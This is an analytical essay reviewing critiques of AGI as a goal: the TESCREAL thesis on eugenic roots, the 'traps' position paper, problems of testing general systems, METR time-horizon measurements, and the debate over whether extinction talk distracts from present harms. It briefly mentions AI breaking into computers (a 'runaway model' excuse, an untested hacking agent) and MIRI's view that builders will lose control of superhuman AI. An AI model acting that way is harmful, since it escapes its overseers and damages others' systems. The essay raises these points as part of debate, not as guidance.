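
1. The seven movements form a single "bundle", because they share ideas and members. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres gives Bostrom as the example. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years.
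2. The bundle descends from eugenics. A first wave of eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979. A second wave hopes to improve people within one generation, through genetic engineering and other technologies. Huxley connects the two. He promoted the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
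3. People and funders from the bundle built the AGI companies. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and also backed DeepMind, after Hassabis approached him following a 2010 conference on the Singularity. In 2015 Thiel, Musk, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a court later convicted of fraud.
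4. Believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, which Gebru and Torres call two sides of the same coin. Both prospects make AGI the most important project in the world, and both suggest that the right people must control it.
5. These beliefs therefore explain the race to AGI and the harm that its products do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, states that the prejudices of earlier eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power".

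A calculation by Bostrom shows how much the vision of paradise could justify to someone who accepted it. Torres quotes it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, and that someone reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

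Bostrom put the result at 10^20 lives (a hundred billion times a billion), but his premises imply an even larger number. The eight billion people now alive look negligible next to either number.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that hardly anyone works on AI for this reason. People who fear advanced AI mostly expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial. Philosophers in these movements generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes and try to defeat them. If Brennan is right, the motivation that Torres attributes to a moral theory comes mostly from a forecast about AI.

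The five steps combine three claims that need different evidence: that the ideas have this history, that they caused the investment in AGI, and that their history discredits the goal. Any of these could be true without the other two.

### The line of descent

The descent from eugenics is clearest for transhumanism. Huxley was a committed eugenicist, and his essay presents control over heredity as a way for humanity to transcend itself. Personal ties later connected transhumanism to AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, and Goertzel, who had taken part in the same movement, edited the first book on AGI. Gebru says she expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AGI but found a direct one when she read Goertzel's work.

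The evidence for the other movements is mostly about attitudes. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding a 1996 email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised and repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not retract the claim about intelligence. For effective altruism, the evidence is a score called PELTIV, which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on members of the community. Globaia, citing an account by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reports that people lost points for an IQ below 120 and that those who worked on poverty or climate change rated lower than those who worked on AI. This shows a willingness to rank people by IQ, but it does not show that effective altruism, which began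 with global poverty, came from eugenics.

Torres's use of Bostrom's "dysgenic" passage is misleading. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if less intelligent people went on having more children, humanity might slowly become less "brainy". Torres quotes this but leaves out what follows, where Bostrom says that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution was too slow for the trend to matter before other developments overtook it. He also expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose more intelligent children. The full passage is therefore weak evidence that he feared large families among the less educated, and better evidence of an interest in what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. The fear itself has little support, because birth rates depend heavily on social conditions, as Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea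 of ‘Race Science’* explains. In Ghana, women who finish secondary school have two or three children, while those who don't finish typically have six.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as eugenics. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics" because it would leave enhancement to individual choice. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, though it accepts that some proposals could worsen inequality. Transhumanists want to improve human biology, but most people associate eugenics with forced sterilisation and murder, and a voluntary programme is open to different objections. Torres suggests that such a programme would restrict people's freedom in practice. That may be right, but it is a prediction about enhancement that Huxley's career cannot confirm.

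Intelligence testing also connects eugenics to AGI. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, argued that mental ability was inherited, and he wrote a novel about a utopia where people had to pass psychological tests before having children. Later eugenicists used IQ tests to sort people into the "fit" and the "feeble-minded". AGI researchers adopted the idea of a measurable general intelligence, and some contributors to Goertzel's book admitted that the subject was unpopular because of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ, class and race. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is partly named after Raymond Cattell, who advocated eugenics.

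This connection, however, runs through academic psychology and does not depend on Extropians or longtermists. The ambition to build a generally intelligent machine is also older than modern transhumanism, since McCarthy and his colleagues wrote the Dartmouth proposal two years before Huxley's essay. Eugenics influenced ideas that AGI researchers use, and several people who promoted AGI were transhumanists, but these facts do not establish a single line of descent from eugenics to AGI.

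### One label for opposing camps

The label "TESCREAL" covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of people AI could have saved. Brennan considers the label most useful in cases like this, where the disagreement rests on shared assumptions that outsiders might miss. Both men think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would easily see that Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections and free speech.

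The label has limited use because knowing that someone belongs to the "bundle" does not reveal whether they would build AGI or ban it, just as knowing that someone believes in elections does not reveal how they will vote. Brennan objects that Torres treats the bundle as a single creed, as if anyone who accepts one of its ideas accepts them all. Torres's definitions are open to this objection because the *Truthdig* essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. The looser definition would include an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and reads a Rationalist blog.

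Yudkowsky's own organisation is the hardest case for the thesis. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when he hoped to build a superintelligence himself. Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) describes him as a source of the AI industry's ideas who then changed his mind. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, now argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

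Torres argues in the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that MIRI objects only to building superintelligence now. In 2024 MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, but that humanity should wait until it knows how to build them safely. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about one another and had fun, though Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice. Torres calls the wish to replace humans with superior digital beings "digital eugenics".

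These quotations show that Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future, but they do not show that MIRI is driving the race. MIRI campaigns to stop every company from building superintelligence, so its long-term hopes are a poor explanation for why companies are building it. Torres also thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban. Torres and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than to Andreessen on what governments should do now.

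Gebru has a different answer for Musk, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded the AI company xAI three months later. She sees no inconsistency. He warned of catastrophe after Google bought DeepMind and then helped to found OpenAI, and he repeated the pattern after Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Gebru's account is persuasive, but business rivalry would also explain his actions.

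Some critics of the label are on the left. James Hughes, who directs a futurist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in an essay, and in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) they still argued for a different kind of futurism. The comparison is unfair because Gebru and Torres describe donations, conferences and friendships that are largely public, and their argument does not depend on a secret plan.

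The term "TESCREAL" has spread further than the argument about eugenics. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In *TESCREAL* (2026), a religion blogger at Patheos quotes the theologian Paolo Benanti, who uses the term for Silicon Valley's general drift towards posthumanism. The blogger adds that fear of extinction holds the seven ideologies together. Scholars of race and technology have kept the link to eugenics. Ali (2019) connected fears about AI with race before the acronym existed, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk", or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*. A reading list from the research institute Data & Society includes both Gebru and Torres's paper and Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data: Eugenics in Big Tech and Our Fight for an Independent Future* (2025).

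### Whether the ideas caused the investment

Torres calls the seven ideologies "a central reason" why companies are trying to create AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but considers the ideologies just as important. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and their claim is about those who set the goals and fund the work.

The claim is strongest for the earliest years, which are hardest to explain by technical success, capital or rivalry between states. Legg had worked for Goertzel before he co-founded DeepMind, and some of the company's first investors moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky. In a February 2023 tweet, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet is the closest thing to direct testimony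 for the causal claim, but it is a single remark, made years later, about a man who opposes the work of Altman's company.

The claim is much weaker for the money that came later. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, and both Microsoft and SoftBank had reason to want a share of a fast-growing business, whether or not they believed in a posthuman future. Torres cites an estimate that the race to superintelligence cost about $1.5 trillion in 2025. Jaiswal reports that, by Gebru and Torres's account, billionaires connected with the bundle have contributed tens of billions of dollars in total. Even $100 billion would be less than 7% of the estimated spending for 2025 alone. Anthropic is an exception among the later companies, since Bankman-Fried's firms supplied 71% of the money it raised in its first year, though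 as investors they may also have wanted a profit.

Many of the scientists who made the technology work also came from outside the bundle. Gebru says this of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Torres recalls that longtermists struggled to interest them in superintelligence. In Gebru's account, two groups merged when companies whose founders believed in AGI hired researchers who knew how to train neural networks. This is plausible, and it limits the ideology's role, because the founders' beliefs would have achieved little without a method that other people had developed for other reasons.

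A small early investment can still matter more than a large late one if the company would not have existed without it. To judge whether that was the case, historians would need documents from the time of each decision, such as DeepMind's first pitches to investors, notes on them from Thiel's fund, emails between OpenAI's founders in 2015, and Microsoft's internal case for investing. The causal claim would be stronger if the early investors had written mainly about the Singularity and expected little profit. It would be weaker if the founders had wanted to build AGI before they met anyone from these movements, or if the investors had treated DeepMind like any other risky start-up.

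Interviews could help too, especially with investors who turned DeepMind down. If they understood the business case as well as Thiel did and lacked only his beliefs about the future, those beliefs probably led him to invest. It would also be useful to compare companies outside the network, such as the Chinese developers that pursue AGI. They may have adopted the goal independently, or they may have copied it from OpenAI, in which case the movements could have influenced them indirectly.

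### What the history can discredit

Rejecting an idea because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, but medical trials aren't considered wrong for using them. The critics' own ideas can be traced to earlier sources too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's language about end-times beliefs to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-20th century. In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres begins the history of selective breeding with Plato, and tracing ideas back that far could link much of Western philosophy to eugenics.

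Both sides sometimes argue this way. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres responds to Avital Balwit's defense of longtermism by first pointing out that she worked at Bostrom's institute and was defending her boss, and then answers her line by line. The last part of Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is about Torres's calls to halt technological innovation and economic growth. Those positions are extreme, but they have no bearing on who funded DeepMind or what Huxley believed.

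The origin of a belief does matter when believers offer their agreement as evidence. If a hundred people expect AGI to bring paradise because they all learned it from the same few writers, their agreement adds little to those writers' arguments. Origins also matter if old prejudices survive in new products, as DAIR claims. But a program that learns from past hiring decisions can discriminate against women even if its designers know nothing about transhumanism, and single-purpose systems did such harm before the race to AGI began. Showing that eugenic attitudes worsen this harm would require evidence of those attitudes in particular design decisions, or evidence that AGI companies build more discriminatory systems than other developers with similar data.

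Torres also has an argument that does not depend on the AGI goal having eugenic roots. Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and concluded that people who expect a paradise of almost infinite value could justify nearly anything to reach it. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on such reasoning, and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. The danger Torres describes is possible, but it would come from what people believe now and would be just as serious if those beliefs had no link to eugenics.

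The practical objections in *The TESCREAL Bundle* also don't depend on the claim about eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that the promise of such systems takes money away from more useful ones. They cite Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages. If that account is accurate, the promise of general AI drove away Lesan's investors regardless of what the people making it believed about eugenics.

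## Arguments against AGI as the goal of research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed practical case against AGI as a goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies, including Google. They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They do not say that AGI created the traps. Researchers also set vague goals and chase test scores in parts of AI unrelated to AGI.

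The paper gives stronger evidence that the traps exist than that pursuing AGI makes them worse. It relies on examples and earlier criticism, and does not compare AGI research with similar research that has other goals.

### The six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word can wrongly assume that they want the same thing. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon". A listener who takes AGI to mean a machine that does most paid work would have heard a different promise than one who imagines a tireless scientist. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, discussed the speech in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, and said that the apparent agreement pushes aside other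 goals. She had once worked for an assistive technology company whose goal was to help its users, not to build general intelligence.

A better definition of AGI can clarify what people mean by the term but still leave them divided over whether to build it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on ten human abilities. The day it appeared, he also argued in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that AGI was the wrong goal for the near term. He rejects definitions based on profit, because the iPhone has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being intelligent. He also finds the weights in the new definition fairly arbitrary and hopes researchers will revise them.

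Vague goals can also produce bad science. In one of the paper's examples, researchers reported that a model could link specific objects to a more general visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination". The experiment cannot test that claim unless someone first defines imagination and says which result would count against the claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that AI researchers often confuse exploratory work, which looks for a hypothesis, with confirmatory work, which tests one. Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author, told Hendrix that people respond to each new model by observing that it works, while a scientist would ask whether it works for the reasons its makers expected.

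Mitchell overstates this point when she says that people pursuing AGI abandon rigorous science. The scaling formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 predicted how well much larger models would perform, so later training runs could have proved it wrong. The goal of AGI may encourage loose claims, but a team pursuing it can still run careful experiments.

Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up the rewards that a system would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate:

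Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight. Making simple environments count for more is a choice, even though the formula looks free of opinion. A hospital would probably choose different weights, since caring for a patient with several illnesses is not simple.

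This is a good reason to state the values behind a measure, but a weaker reason to stop measuring. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that "health" also involves judgments about what is desirable, but doctors still measure blood pressure. The equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition are visible, so anyone who dislikes them can change them and recalculate the total.

In a goal lottery, luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the competition for top scores on popular tests, which brings researchers money and prestige even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. A later example is the chart published by METR, a small non-profit that evaluates AI models, which shows the length of the tasks they can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that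 OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's scores on the chart. Companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that its curve will keep rising.

The paper's own historical example supports both sides. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while industry invested in "expert systems" built from hand-written rules. That mistake is a reason both to fund several approaches at once and to be careful about dismissing unpopular goals, which AGI was when Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind.

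Generality debt refers to the problems that result when developers use a tool's flexibility to put off decisions. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Suppose a company releases a general assistant without deciding whether it should give medical advice. People ask it about their symptoms anyway. When many users already rely on the assistant, the company has to decide how certain it must be before it answers and who is responsible for mistakes. The word "general" makes it easier to put off such decisions because it has so many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight, including the number of tasks a system can do and its ability to handle data unlike anything in its training.

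Leaving decisions to users can also be a strength. The makers of the first personal computers left their uses open, and users found purposes the makers had not thought of. But whether this is sensible depends on who bears the risk. The company gains from an early release, while bad advice may harm a patient.

The last trap, normalized exclusion, is the habit of leaving affected people and other disciplines out of decisions about what AI is for. The paper's example is image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas. The fault became public in 2015, and companies had still not properly fixed it eight years later. The example shows what can go wrong when developers overlook some of the people their product will affect, but the software had a narrow purpose, so the case is not evidence that AGI makes the problem worse.

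Cost is better evidence for a link between exclusion and AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much AI the company's own researchers use, valued at the prices it charges customers. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, or about $48,000 over 20 working days. Use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. Few university departments could afford this for even one researcher, which strengthens the companies' hold on the field's goals.

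### What the critics want instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically and pursue many goals by many methods. For example, the field could divide its computing power more evenly among different approaches, instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They also want users, experts from other fields, people affected by AI and the workers who label its data to help choose the goals.

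They consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They concede that they cannot rule this out, and that Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people usually embrace AGI because they want one large vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that the term has acquired so much cultural meaning that careful definitions can no longer prevent hype. If the field must have a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

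That proposal fails their own test of specificity because it is vaguer than most definitions of AGI. OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would use democratic debate to decide what the phrase means, with those in charge answerable to the people affected. This differs from OpenAI's approach in who decides, but a public body could in principle use the same process to choose AGI.

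Breadth alone is a weak objection to AGI as a research goal, since other sciences have done well with broad goals. Cancer research doesn't need a single test for "curing cancer" to justify it, because researchers divide the goal into trials of a particular treatment for a particular tumour. AGI researchers can divide their goal too, and Google DeepMind has proposed doing so by cognitive ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that a unifying goal may be crucial in some cases, such as collective action on climate change. But AGI differs from a cancer cure in that many people do not want it to exist or do not want a private company to own it, whereas nearly everyone would welcome a cure, whoever found it.

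### A system with no specification

Gebru and Torres make an engineering objection that goes further than the generality debt argument. Engineers test a product against a specification, which states what the product must do and under what conditions. A system meant to do everything has no specification, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". In a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, Gebru called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice".

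Ordinary safety engineering supports part of this argument. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains that engineers who need very high reliability must know exactly what a system should do in every situation they care about, know the conditions it will face, and understand its parts well enough to predict that the whole will work.

Comparing two imaginary products, one that looks for tumours in breast scans and one that serves as a general assistant, shows where the difficulty lies.

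| Part of the test plan | Tumour classifier | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag scans that may show cancer | Help with whatever the user asks |
| Inputs | Scans of women aged 50 to 70, from named machines | Any text, image or file |
| Correct answer | Result of a biopsy or later check-ups | Often a matter of judgment |
| Pass mark | Find 95% of cancers, with a limit on false alarms | Different for a poem, a tax return and a drug dose |
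| Outside the scope | Other patients and other kinds of scan | Nothing, unless the developer forbids it |

The classifier's testers can calculate how many cases they need. To measure a detection rate of about 95% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

scans from women known to have cancer. To check the rate separately in five ethnic groups, they need about 2,280. A large hospital network could collect these.

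If the assistant's testers listed 1,000 tasks in 20 languages and wanted the same precision for each combination, they would have to grade more than nine million answers, and users would still ask for things not on the list. If they instead took a random sample of real conversations, about 456 would be enough to estimate an average failure rate of 5% with that precision, however varied the conversations were.

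But an average can hide rare, serious failures. If testers see no serious failure in n random conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million conversations with no serious failure. An assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day could meet that standard and still fail seriously up to 100 times a day.

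Defenders of general systems can reply that people should test each use separately. A hospital that uses a general model only to read breast scans can apply the same test plan it would use for a classifier built for that task. Similarly, a medical board examines a surgeon in surgery rather than in every human ability. This reply answers the objection where an organisation controls how people use the model, but it helps little with a public chatbot or an agent that chooses its own steps.

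Developers can also test for particular dangers, as they do under frontier safety frameworks. They can check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without defining everything the model is for. However, such tests only cover dangers that someone has thought of. A defined task does not guarantee safety either, since a hiring program has one and can still discriminate.

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust a general system's work without testing the system itself. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the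 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They did not need to know how Claude worked or what else it might do.

Gebru and Torres's objection is weakest where someone can check each result before relying on it, and much stronger for medical or legal advice, which people often seek because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

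### Measuring progress without defining AGI

METR's chart is another reply to the complaint that nobody can measure progress towards AGI. It leaves AGI undefined and measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built the original version from three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

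METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's "time horizon" and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR's latest figures appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

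Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that the chart does not measure it. If b were 1 in the formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The true value of b may differ, but the horizon always shortens as the required success rate rises.

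The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer had to be able to score all the original tasks, and that none involved dealing with other agents. He also criticises METR for basing the human times on a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

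OpenAI's internal estimates suggest a similar gap. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work was a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. They probably do at present, but the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

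Time horizons give researchers a specific quantity to argue about, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked. These measurements do not show that AGI is near or that longer tasks are the right goal.

### Criticisms that progress has overtaken

The mathematical results of 2026 have badly weakened those criticisms of the AGI goal that assume current methods cannot go much further. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts how quickly the results came. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters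 had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, a group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

Two months before the Riemann proof, Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender had warned readers against the excitement in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They argued that AI's mathematical achievements were less novel than they looked. That argument does not hold for the Riemann proof, which mathematicians had sought since 1859. The proof does not affect another of their arguments, that a company shifts responsibility from itself to its product when it blames a "runaway model" for breaking into someone's computers.

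Marcus has a better defence of his scepticism. He now says his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" concerned only the limits of making models larger. He credits much of the recent progress to tools that follow explicit rules, such as programs that run and check code. Lean, the specialised checker that verified the Riemann proof, is one of these tools, so the proof fits his account of how AI improves. It fits less well with his advice to concentrate on narrow tools, because a general-purpose model did much of the work of finding it.

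Marcus's economic argument is also dated. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that 95% of companies running AI pilot projects had seen little or no return. The study described early projects with the models of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Anthropic's stock market launch in November was the largest in history. But the launch only shows what investors expect, and customers could still be disappointed.

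The claim that AI's abilities are uneven has held up better. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress sped up after the first "reasoning" models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Marcus can reasonably say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that a model could run a school. But a critic who rests the whole case against AGI on such gaps relies on a weakness that companies are spending heavily to remove.

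### Criticisms that do not depend on weak AI

Other criticisms would apply even if AGI were built and worked. Building a machine that could do every job would not settle who should own it, who should receive the income from its work, or whether the public had agreed to build it. Salvaggio argues that disagreeing and deciding together is part of what people want from democratic politics. An AGI asked how to solve climate change, as some people imagine, might produce a better plan and still deprive people of that process.

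Several of the objections become more serious as AI improves. An untested agent that can break into well-defended computers is more dangerous than an untested assistant that writes poor emails. The objection that the AGI goal concentrates power also becomes more serious, because control of a more capable system is worth more. Marcus cites a similar concern from Yoshua Bengio, that building general systems with more autonomy may not serve human interests. Critics can make these objections without believing that AGI is hype, and some oppose the goal because they think a company might reach it.

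Companies' control over the evidence about their progress is already a practical problem. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then blacked out the most important evidence, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders could not judge how well the data supported the conclusion. METR's researchers can enter such a company only with its permission, which lets the companies whose progress most needs checking limit what outsiders can examine.

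## Arguments over whether extinction risk distracts from present harm

Many critics of the AGI goal also object to warnings that AGI could kill everyone. They hold that attention to existential risk reduces attention to the harm that AI systems already cause, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. The hypothesis has an individual form, which concerns what people worry about, and an institutional form, which concerns policy, funding and research, and either could be true without the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi that count against a simple version of the individual form, but it treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

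Alex Hanna, research director at the institute Gebru founded, and Emily Bender argued in 2024 that AI companies' unscientific reports about imaginary dangers misdirect regulators. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as harms AI already causes. One of their examples of misdirection is the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023. Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless and say they hint at a theoretical apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks.

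*Nature* had made a similar case in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. A month earlier, hundreds of people had signed a Center for AI Safety statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The editorial argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, and that this competition attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also says such warnings let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leave other communities out.

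Critics have kept making this argument as AI has improved. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker telling a conference in November 2025 that AI is "already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies talk about the dangers of their products to distract from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

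### The premises of the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn these complaints into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
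2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it displaces work on present harm.

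| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Does it displace work on present harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; investment could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy discussions | Partly; academics and civil society groups also take part | Probably not; tobacco and energy executives had similar influence and played risks down | It could, when executives resist regulation |
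| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence; Google publicly apologised for biased images | Probably not; OpenAI staff alleged that the company stopped them from warning regulators | It could, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Mostly not; California passed laws on deepfakes | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

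Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

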